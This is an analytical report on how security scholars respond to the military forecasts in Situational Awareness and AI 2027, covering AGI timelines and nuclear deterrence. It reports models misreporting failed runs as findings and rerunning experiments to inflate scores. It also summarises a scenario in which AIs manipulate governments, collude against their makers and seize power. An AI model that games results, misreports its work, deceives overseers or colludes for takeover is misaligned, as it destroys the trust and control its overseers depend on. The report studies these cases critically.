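# How defense and security analysts have answered the military claims of AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

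## What the two documents say about war, and when it happens

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, are long forecasts of how artificial intelligence may develop in the late 2020s. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, who both used to work at the AI company OpenAI, think AI may well overtake people at almost all intellectual work within a few years, and that the country which gets there first could upset the military balance between the United States and China. Scholars of war, defense analysts and security commentators have been answering such claims since. Some name the two documents, while others attack only the assumptions that the documents share.

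Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that results when AI systems take over AI research. Both forecasts begin with AI research rather than weapons and reach war only at the end of a chain of events, so the timing of war depends largely on how long each step takes.

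### From automated scientists to a disarmed rival

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI much smarter than people, until OpenAI fired him in April 2024. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that, by his account, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He released his 165-page essay series on June 4, 2024, and Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the same thesis. He therefore stands to gain if investors believe him, though that doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

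Aschenbrenner observes that the computing power behind leading models has roughly tripled each year, and that better algorithms have added a similar gain. He also counts the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can work alone. He extends these trends to 2027 and finds it "strikingly plausible" that models will by then do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. That is a narrower test than the usual definition of AGI, but it is the one that matters for his argument, because hundreds of millions of such models could then compress ten years of algorithmic progress into one. He expects superintelligence by the end of the decade.

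The military argument in *Situational Awareness* begins with the claim that superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the smartest human scientist. Aschenbrenner supposes that this workforce, assigned to weapons research, would get through a century of military technology in less than ten years. He illustrates this with a sped-up twentieth century, in which an army of horses, rifles and trenches acquires modern tanks within a couple of years. It gets supersonic fighters, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles a couple of years later, and after another couple of years, stealth and precision weapons that can defeat an enemy who never sees the attacker.

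To show what such a jump would be worth in battle, he turns to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world. Its troops, tanks and artillery roughly equaled or outnumbered those of the American-led coalition, and they had had plenty of time to dig in, which would normally oblige an attacker to bring three or five times as many soldiers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures the coalition lost 292 dead and the Iraqis between 20,000 and 50,000; the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He puts the difference down to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, in guided munitions, early stealth, better sensors and better tank sights, and he stresses that none of this was "godlike". A lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence, he concludes, could be just as decisive. (Whether superiority of this kind brings the political results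 that a victor wants is a separate matter, and Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* takes it up.)

Aschenbrenner does not explain how an AI lead of one to three years becomes a weapons lead of 20 to 30 years, but readers can estimate this from the rate of progress he gives. A century of progress in a decade is ten years of technology per calendar year. At that rate, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 or 30 years of technology, which matches the gap in the Gulf War. A one-year lead is worth only ten years, unless progress is faster than tenfold, as his phrase "less than a decade" allows. A six-month lead would be worth about five.

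By this arithmetic, a lead of months is not enough, but *Situational Awareness* also claims, on different reasoning, that "mere months" could be decisive. If the intelligence explosion is rapid, a few months might separate AI of roughly human ability from AI that is substantially superhuman, and having the first superintelligences might be enough even before they were widely deployed. Aschenbrenner suggests hacking that shuts down the rival's armed forces, limited drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader with instant death, and new bioweapons. He hedges this part with "plausible" and "perhaps". The claim about months seems to depend mostly on hacking, since it requires the least manufacturing of the three.

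Situational Awareness also argues that industrial growth would give the leader a military advantage, though more slowly. It predicts that once robots can do physical work, growth rates would reach tens of percent a year, and "within at most a decade" the leader's economy would dwarf those of its rivals. Robot factories could then produce missile interceptors by the million and drones by the billion.

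Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War cannot by itself show that technology would overcome China or Russia. In this dispute, a decisive military advantage means superiority so great that a rival could not resist even with nuclear weapons. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, prevents such an advantage. Submarines are central to this capability, and an OpenAI paper on international security explains that their value as a deterrent depends on how hard they are to detect. To eliminate a rival's second-strike capability, an attacker would need a disarming first strike, one that destroys or disables all of the rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them.

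Aschenbrenner thinks this will probably become possible. He writes that the advantage would be "decisive enough even to preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent", and describes several ways it could happen. Better sensors and analysis could find mobile missile launchers and the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip across the border, locate the nuclear forces and sabotage them. Missile defense could improve until the leader has thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile; he cites Iran's 300-missile attack on Israel, in which defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of the missiles. Finally, he mentions technologies nobody has yet conceived, such as a way to switch off all the weapons remotely. All but the last of these would require making and deploying large amounts of equipment, and he doesn't estimate how long that would take.

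Situational Awareness grants that the limits of science are unknown and that there are "many frictions that could slow things down", but argues that a decisive advantage needs no miracles and that a billion superintelligent scientists could do a lot. Its firmest statement of the conclusion is that armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years".

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner does not take an American lead for granted. He argues that China can already make good enough chips, can build power plants faster than the United States, and can steal the key algorithms from poorly secured American laboratories. He wants the democracies to have a lead of about two years, partly so that they have time to slow down for safety, and fears that it will be only two months. He also expects the approach to superintelligence to be dangerous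 in itself. The incentives to strike first would at the outset be "tremendous", and he expects AGI around 2027, the year by which observers of Taiwan think China may be ready to invade. He explains in a footnote that a country that is behind would want to disable its rival's superintelligence clusters (the data centers that run it) before the rival has turned them into a physical advantage. He concedes there that the country would have no time to strike if superintelligence conferred a decisive advantage at once.

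### The scenario, month by month

*AI 2027* covers similar ground in a story. Kokotajlo wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Their organization, the AI Futures Project, published it on April 3, 2025. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions have read it, including Vice President Vance. The title refers to the year the authors considered most likely for AGI. Their median estimates were somewhat later, and they have since revised their dates.

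AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, and members of the Chinese Communist Party discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel the West's advantage in chips. Late that year the Pentagon starts contracting with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow integration.

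In AI 2027, the first clash comes in February 2027. OpenBrain shows the government its new model, Agent-2, and officials are most interested in its hacking ability. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once, which the Pentagon considers a critical advantage. Chinese spies then steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do no serious immediate damage because China has already moved 40 percent of its AI computing power into a guarded zone and cut its outside connections. Both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

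In March of the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that does the job of the best human programmer faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. By August it has a superhuman AI researcher. That month, American defense officials take seriously possibilities that were hypothetical a year before, including that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and that a six-month lead could be enough to leave an opponent "blind and defenseless." The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centers with conventional weapons, as a last resort. In Beijing, where DeepCent is now two months behind, hawks urge action against Taiwan, the source of more than 80 percent of American AI chips.

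In October a committee of company and government representatives learns that OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-4, may be working against its makers. The story then splits into two endings.

In AI 2027's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people, and superintelligence exists by December 2027. During 2028, Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using its own AI to build terrifying weapons and prepare a nuclear first strike, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Agent-5 promises weapons that can resist "whatever China can produce within a few months", where the few months could be either Agent-5's delivery time or China's. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues list what the weapons might include. One is a fleet of perhaps a few thousand undersea drones that would find and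 follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack together and "neutralize a second-strike". Another is a small attack drone that needs no radio signal and that spies could smuggle in large numbers to within a few kilometers of data centers and bases.

Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 both sides have insect-sized drones that can poison infantry, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, new missile interceptors, and new missiles that are harder to intercept. Neither side uses these weapons on the other. The two countries agree to stop the build-up and to replace both AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. The agreement is a trick by the two AIs, which have made their own bargain. In the middle of 2030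 Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, kills nearly everyone, and sends drones after the survivors.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, rebuilds with models that people can supervise, and loses its lead as a result. By December 2027 the two countries are level, and China considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. The US government has meanwhile given OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, and OpenBrain regains a small lead. In February 2028 the President chooses a strategy under the slogan "We win, they lose", hoping that China will not fight, or that the two sides can reach a deal before a war goes nuclear.

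This branch also has the fullest account of production. American factories build about a million cars a month, and if OpenBrain bought and converted a tenth of those factories, it might make 100,000 robots a month. Planners project a million a month by the middle of 2028. That total includes assembly-line equipment and vehicles as well as humanoid robots, so it is not a count of weapons. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that the conversion is faster than any in history, but defend the speed by arguing that superintelligences would direct every worker and chase every supplier. As a partial precedent they cite, with a "massive grain of salt", a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a giant data center in about a tenth of the usual time. Production reaches a million robots a month about half a year earlier in this branch than in the race ending, even though superintelligence comes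 four months later.

By May 2028 there is a robot army, smaller than human armies but much more advanced, and the Pentagon gets priority for new robots. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty in July, and in August the narrator says war "has been averted for now". Around 2030 a bloodless, drone-assisted coup ends Communist rule in China, after years of preparation by both countries' AIs.

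### What the authors assert and what their characters fear

*AI 2027* contains no war between the United States and China through 2030. The scenario includes thefts, cyberattacks, troop movements, threats and an arms race, and both endings then include a treaty. In the ending that turns catastrophic, the catastrophe is an AI takeover. The arms race contributes to it by giving each government a reason to hand its AI more and more control.

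In AI 2027, the lines about a six-month lead and nuclear deterrence are questions that worried officials ask in August 2027. Agent-5 is manipulating its listeners when it describes the Chinese threat, although the narrator confirms a year later that both sides have the new weapons. AI 2027 includes submarine-hunting drones in what it calls a very incomplete list of ideas, and no submarine's deterrent fails in a contest between the United States and China.

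*AI 2027* makes a military claim directly, not just through its story, in the summary that accompanies the scenario. It says the leading country would "by default accumulate a decisive technological and military advantage", so the race must end in war, a deal or what amounts to surrender by the side that is behind. It does not define "decisive", say whether the advantage covers a disarming first strike, or give a date for it. The claim is therefore weaker than Aschenbrenner's, which explicitly includes the nuclear deterrent.

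Some details of the plot even weaken the stronger claim. A Chinese zone with its cables unplugged withstands American hacking in February 2027. In the slowdown ending, cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow Chinese AI progress by about 25 percent at the end of 2027 and by 40 percent two months later, which is a serious handicap but well short of paralysis. Kokotajlo and colleagues also cite a theoretical paper that they read as predicting an eventual advantage for cyberdefense as AI improves. In December 2027, Agent-5 is already superintelligent, but it decides against an open coup because people could still shut it down, are ahead in physical capabilities and have nuclear weapons. Data centers are harder targets than most military networks, so the comparison with Aschenbrenner's superhuman hacking is loose.

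### Five intervals and a lead

This report uses six terms to describe the path from AI research to military superiority. The arrival date is the year when AI that can automate AI research is assumed to exist. Takeoff time is the time from then until superintelligence. Production time is the time from the idea for a weapon to tested weapons made in quantity. Fielding time is how long armed forces need to train with a new weapon, organize around it and use it well. Countermeasure time is how long a rival needs to make the weapon less effective, with or without equal AI. The lead is how many months or years one country's AI is ahead of another's.

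| | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival date | 2027, "strikingly plausible" | March 2027 (coding) to August 2027 (all AI research) |
| Takeoff time | No exact figure; ten years of algorithmic progress in one year, superintelligence by the end of the decade | Race ending: four to nine months. Slowdown ending: eight to thirteen months |
| Production time | No figure for any weapon; a century of military technology in under ten years | No figure for tested weapons; large arsenals within one to two years of superintelligence |
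| Fielding time | No figure; "frictions" in general | No figure; integration "slow" in late 2026, rapid by 2028 |
| Countermeasure time | No figure | No figure; both sides field weapons and counters by 2029 |
| Lead | One to three years decisive, possibly "mere months" | Two to three months in late 2027; officials fear the effect of six |

Both documents describe AI fairly exactly but are vague about armed forces. Even the exact figures are less certain than they look. *AI 2027* notes that progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in its story. At the slowest pace, the year's events would take about five years. The production figures in the right-hand column come from the plot's dates, because *AI 2027* never estimates how long it takes to design, test and build a weapon.

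There can be a very long delay between knowing how to build something and having it. OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of where it was expected to be when that submarine retired. Knowledge might advance much faster than a shipyard can build, but an attacker would also need much the same kind of factories and procurement offices to get its new sensors.

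A short lead can be dangerous even if production is slow. Suppose the leader reaches superintelligence six months before its rival, and each country then takes two years to produce and field new weapons. The leader has its weapons after two years and the rival has the same weapons after two and a half, so for six months only the leader has them. If both sides are equally slow, the delay postpones the danger but does not reduce it.

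Countermeasures can shrink the leader's advantage. A rival that learns of a weapon while it is still a design has two years to prepare, so a defense that takes eighteen months would be ready before the weapon. The rival could also use those two years to steal the design, sabotage the factories or, as Aschenbrenner fears, attack. A lead of a few months is therefore decisive only if the rival cannot see the weapon coming or cannot counter it in time, and the leader can win before the rival catches up. Superhuman hacking might meet those conditions. Several thousand undersea drones seem much less likely to, because the leader would have to build and launch them, then keep them trailing submarines that are trying to evade them.

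## Trent Kannegieter's case against AGI by 2027

Trent Kannegieter (2024) challenged the first step in Aschenbrenner's argument, the arrival date of AGI, within two months of its publication. *AI Timelines and National Security*, which Lawfare published on August 2, 2024, responds to *Situational Awareness* by name and argues that "AGI by 2027" is too early, probably by a long way. Kannegieter came from industry rather than from the study of war. He had been chief of staff at SparkAI, a machine-learning company that John Deere bought in 2023, and was about to enter Yale Law School. The article barely discusses weapons, but if AI cannot automate AI research by 2027, the rest of Aschenbrenner's timetable slips too.

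### Why the date is a security question

Kannegieter worries most that leaders who see the contest for superintelligence as a matter of survival, and expect it to be over in a few years, "could potentially rationalize almost anything to win the AI race." As precedents, he cites the red scares of the Cold War and the domino theory, which helped take the United States into Vietnam. He thinks governments might nationalize AI laboratories, restrict foreign researchers or ban certain large models, and that such steps could stifle the research that would make AI safe.

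Kannegieter argues that a ten-year delay in AGI would be enough to change the advice, because it would allow time for safety research and for building trust between governments. Kannegieter adds that even 2037 would be early by AI researchers' estimates. In a survey, they gave a 50 percent chance of automating work like their own by 2060, and their forecast for automating all labor didn't reach 50 percent until after 2100.

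The survey is weak evidence, though. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 AI researchers, apparently the same one, in which respondents gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Together, the answers imply that AI could do every job thirteen years before it could do AI research, so the respondents probably had no settled view of the date.

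### High schoolers and puzzles

Kannegieter bases his technical case on four "leaps of faith" he finds in *Situational Awareness*. The first is Aschenbrenner's use of school years to measure models. Aschenbrenner rates GPT-2 as roughly a preschooler and GPT-4, four years later, as a smart high schooler, so another jump of the same size should produce something like a top graduate student. Kannegieter replies that the abilities of models and people can't be measured on the same scale. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few teenagers can, but models also invented court cases and recommended glue for thickening pizza sauce.

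Kannegieter was right that AI's abilities are uneven, and they have remained so. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave leading models some of the regular work of their employer, the research group Epoch AI. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models. But uneven ability is little evidence of when AGI will arrive. Aschenbrenner's argument requires AI that can do AI research, and such a system might still be bad at many things that a high schooler does easily.

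Kannegieter's second, much more ambitious objection is that large language models "can't reason". He argues that they reproduce correlations in their training data and so fail when a problem is really new. (At one point he equates reasoning with consciousness, but his argument doesn't depend on that.) As evidence, he cites models that had learned "A is B" but could not work out that B is A, and GPT-4's failure to get above 10 percent in arithmetic once the numbers reached five digits. He also cites ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that deliberately avoid language, on which the best score in July 2024 was 43 percent, against a human average of 84. Aschenbrenner had said that the field was running out of benchmarks, and Kannegieter presents ARC as proof that it wasn't.

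The ARC evidence was out of date in less than five months. On December 20, 2024, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7 percent within the contest's $10,000 computing limit, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, which makes the result slightly less impressive. By November 2026, ARC Prize's results table listed GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on the original puzzles and 95.8 percent on a harder second set.

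The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is a better test of Kannegieter's claim because it consists of unfamiliar games with no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Brian Buntz (2026) reported in Research & Development World that every leading model scored below 1 percent when the test came out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public and finds that Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96 percent of levels. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, recording where the objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. These notes look very much like the working model of an unfamiliar world that Kannegieter thought correlation could not produce.

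Astra's results on these games also bear on what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", which means releasing abilities a model already has by giving it tools, memory or better prompts. Kannegieter doubted this would achieve much, since tools don't make a model more discerning. Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and the same model scored 99.9 percent when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

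The same is true in mathematics. When Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was still below 10 percent in early 2026, and that its successor Fable 5 reached 88 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98. Epoch revised the problems during this period, but the revision is very unlikely to account for most of the rise.

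So the claim that models can't reason has failed, at least in any sense that matters for forecasting. Kannegieter ruled out AGI within three years only "without additional innovation", and there has been a great deal of innovation. But that qualification doesn't help his case much, because Aschenbrenner was counting on better algorithms and unhobbling as well as bigger computers. A narrower doubt remains. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, says it is not calling Astra AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real-world situations lack.

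### Data and made-up answers

The third leap is assuming that laboratories won't run short of training data. Kannegieter cites a median estimate that high-quality public data could run out by 2028. He adds that copyright suits might remove some of it sooner, and that AI-written text could contaminate the rest. None of this had stopped progress by the end of 2026. The 2028 estimate may still prove right, but it matters less now because models can learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer.

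Aschenbrenner cited AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, as a guide to training general intelligence. Kannegieter answered that Go has clear wins and losses, whereas most tasks give a model no such signal to learn from. This distinction was a fairly good predictor of where progress would be fastest.

Another part of the data objection has held up. Much of what experts know has never been written down, and some of it may be impossible to write down. Hong and colleagues' results fit this. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the standards that Epoch sets for its human staff. They did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgment or a feel for patterns in examples. After seeing many samples of Epoch's house style, Fable 5.1 still produced a cluttered graphic where a human designer drew a clean one. Epoch would have rejected or revised the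 work on every task, so every task counted as a failure. Models are improving, however. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

The last leap concerns hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that models produce. Kannegieter thinks an automated researcher that made things up even occasionally, and then built on its errors, would soon be useless. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called hallucinations "an inherent feature" of language models, and *Situational Awareness* uses the word only once.

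The problem remained in late 2026. When Astra misread its own failed runs at Epoch, it produced a false but plausible finding that would have misled anyone who built on it. Whether errors accumulate as Kannegieter feared depends on how easily someone can catch them. A proof checker will catch a false step in mathematics, but no such program exists for a research plan.

### Speeding up research and taking it over

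AI research contains both kinds of work, so the arrival date depends on how much of it a machine can check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that required the whole process. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours on specialized chips, without internet access, to invent a new way of improving an already trained model. The standard for comparison was a method that has an AI teach itself from its previous mistakes, taken from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

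The models' write-ups were worse than their results. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would make a useless method look good, and their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate their scores. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person therefore has to check everything, which is the problem Kannegieter predicted, although this behavior isn't strictly hallucination. Two newer models, which had probably been trained on the human paper, also failed to match it.

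One experiment with one target method is limited evidence, and there is evidence on the other side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known faults in models, such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. In this study, the agents could measure their progress on public benchmarks. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise argues that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, and that this is only part of research.

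AI can also speed up research a good deal without taking it over. METR, an independent evaluation organization, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings: Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance tentatively accounts for 80 percent of the current acceleration. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check many of the findings.

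Even the low estimates are hard to reconcile with Kannegieter's description of a research assistant overwhelmed by its own fabrications, but they also fall far short of Aschenbrenner's ten years of progress in one. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calculates that a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away. The extrapolation is indeed naive, given that the range of estimates starts at 1.1. As of December 2026, AI had not automated AI research, and Aschenbrenner's date would not pass for another year.

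Some people in the industry think AGI is already here. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". But Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "spiritual concept". The failures at Epoch suggest that his claim was premature by the ordinary definition of AGI.

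### What forecasters expect now

Forecasts in late 2026 disagree more about what happens once models do most of the research than about whether models can reason. Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel reasons from mathematics, where AI has made enormous progress by persistently combining known ideas. Patel thinks this approach suits AI research even better than mathematics, because laboratories want recipes that work and don't much care about theory. The Epoch experiment is a problem for this view, since it called for exactly such a recipe.

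In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will improve itself explosively over the next three years on a fixed stock of computing power. Kokotajlo, in the same conversation, puts that chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, a safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. The war scholar Jon Lindsay gives AGI a probability close to zero.

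These forecasts concern different events, so averaging them would be meaningless. Still, Kannegieter's ten-year delay is now toward the cautious end of the range among people who follow the technology closely, though Erdil's median is later.

Kannegieter can no longer confidently call the deadline false, but his policy warning doesn't depend on that. On Erdil's numbers, a government that took drastic steps to win a race by 2029 would have acted too early in at least four cases out of five, while one that assumed it had a decade would be unprepared in as many as one in five, which is too often to ignore. Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to judge a measure by how much harm it would do if the date is wrong. Better protection against theft of model weights is worth having on either timetable, but nationalizing the laboratories or shutting out foreign researchers is much harder to justify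 when the date is so uncertain.

Kannegieter also assumes that people who believe AGI is near will want to race. Some do, but Christiano wants to pause work on more capable algorithms until safety and security catch up. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty may be necessary. Early arrival is a reason to race only if the winner gains a decisive advantage and the loser can't prevent it. Kannegieter quotes Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence would bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", but never examines it.

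## James Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, examines the claim that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, which Kannegieter did not address. His chapter, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. The research organization RAND published the volume in September 2025 with Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania. In a footnote, Fearon cites Aschenbrenner as one of many writers who think AI could matter as much as the nuclear revolution. He doesn't cite *AI 2027*, and most of the chapter addresses the general idea rather than any one author.

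Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to let one country conquer or disarm another that has well-protected nuclear weapons. If he is right, the prospect of China building advanced AI first doesn't justify panic, an all-out arms race or an attack on Chinese laboratories. He expects AI's worst effects on security to come from individuals and small groups who use it to make biological or chemical weapons, and from propaganda that destroys trust.

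Unlike Kannegieter, Fearon does not dispute the forecasters' dates. He uses "AGI" more broadly than most, to cover everything from today's language models to superintelligence, because people have claimed revolutionary military effects for all of it. His arguments, he writes, "do not depend critically on how soon" the more advanced kinds arrive. An early arrival would worry him mainly because governments might panic and malicious people might obtain the technology.

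### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, thinks the important change in the nuclear revolution was that a country could now destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. He considers this more important than the size of the explosions, which people tend to associate with that revolution. A state with nuclear weapons can therefore devastate its enemy even after losing every battle.

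Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy, 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have needed a great power's protection against a determined invader. Now it can deter an invasion by itself. The United States has thousands more warheads, but that hasn't led Kim Jong Un to give up his weapons or change much else. The example is imperfect because North Korea survived for half a century before its first nuclear test, with China as an ally and, as Fearon notes, with Seoul within easy range of its conventional weapons.

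Fearon compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which is decided by size, strength and skill, so the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, or even limited nuclear damage. The side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the bid, so the balance of interests matters at least as much as the balance of forces. Kim Jong Un, for example, presumably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him.

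Aschenbrenner's example, the Gulf War, was a contest of military strength, and so is the contest he imagines between an economy full of robot factories and one without them. Those factories matter much less in a nuclear standoff, where the poorer side can still accept a risk of nuclear war that the richer side won't. Aschenbrenner's case therefore depends on neutralizing the rival's nuclear forces, and Fearon thinks only a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense could do that.

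Fearon accepts that the first country to use AI well in battle might seize territory that matters less to its nuclear-armed opponent, or defeat a country with no nuclear weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He says speed could matter in these conventional cases because the defender needs time to adapt.

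### Calvinball

Fearon thinks arguments about superintelligence often resemble Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If someone suggests that AI could break into a country's nuclear command network, he answers that the country should disconnect the network from the outside world. If they then suggest that AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the network, Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do about that, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five biggest problems in such a world. If AI perfects missile defense, he says, the other side can smuggle bombs in, as drug traffickers smuggle drugs. He says it "would really be something" if AI could stop all the smuggling too.

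Fearon argues that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, there are endless threats and no protection against them. The only rational course would then be to destroy all such research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing for these powers would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who treats almost unlimited powers as a reason for America to get them first. Aschenbrenner can reply that someone will build superintelligence anyway. The assumption that AI could do anything physics allows could also be true, even if its consequences for policy are terrible.

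Fearon therefore proposes limits on what superintelligence could do, though he admits they are loose. It could not travel faster than light. It could not predict which way a general will attack if the general decides by a private coin toss, at least until the order goes out. It also could not predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because too many invisible interactions affect the outcome, just as they affect next week's lottery numbers.

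Randomization is a weaker protection than it sounds. An attacker with enough drones could watch all four roads a missile launcher might take, so it may not need to predict which one the launcher will use.

The last limit Fearon describes is collective choice. People with different goals and knowledge still have to turn a brilliant design for a drone swarm into factories, production lines and military routines. He cites Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of mild conditions. He also cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows, roughly, that no voting system short of dictatorship can guarantee that nobody gains by lying about their preferences. Both theorems are solid, but neither limits how fast an arms program can go. Governments have built weapons quickly without a perfect voting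 rule, and the scenario in *AI 2027* includes factories where AI does the planning and robots do much of the work. Fearon's practical point about delay is stronger, especially for armed forces that still consist mostly of people.

### A thousand steps and no rehearsal

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy several submarines at about the same time, along with mobile launchers, bombers that may be hidden or in the air, and buried stores of weapons. Fearon argues that even if AI could locate them all, the attack would need a huge number of sensors, missiles and people to perform exactly as intended. He can't see how AI could reliably estimate the chance of success when so many uncertain steps must go right and nobody can test them together.

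The following example is this reference's own, not Fearon's. If the attack has 1,000 steps, each step works 99.9 percent of the time, and one failure makes no other more or less likely, then the chance that every step works is about 37 percent (0.999^1,000). Small changes in these assumptions change the result a lot.

| Assumption | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable | 37% |
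| Each step 99.99% reliable instead | 90% |
| Each step 99.9% reliable, with an equally reliable independent backup | 99.9% |
| The same backups, but a tenth of failures disable both copies | 90% |
| No backups, but all 1,000 steps always work or fail together | 99.9% |
| No backups, independent steps, but the attacker can tolerate three failures | 98% |

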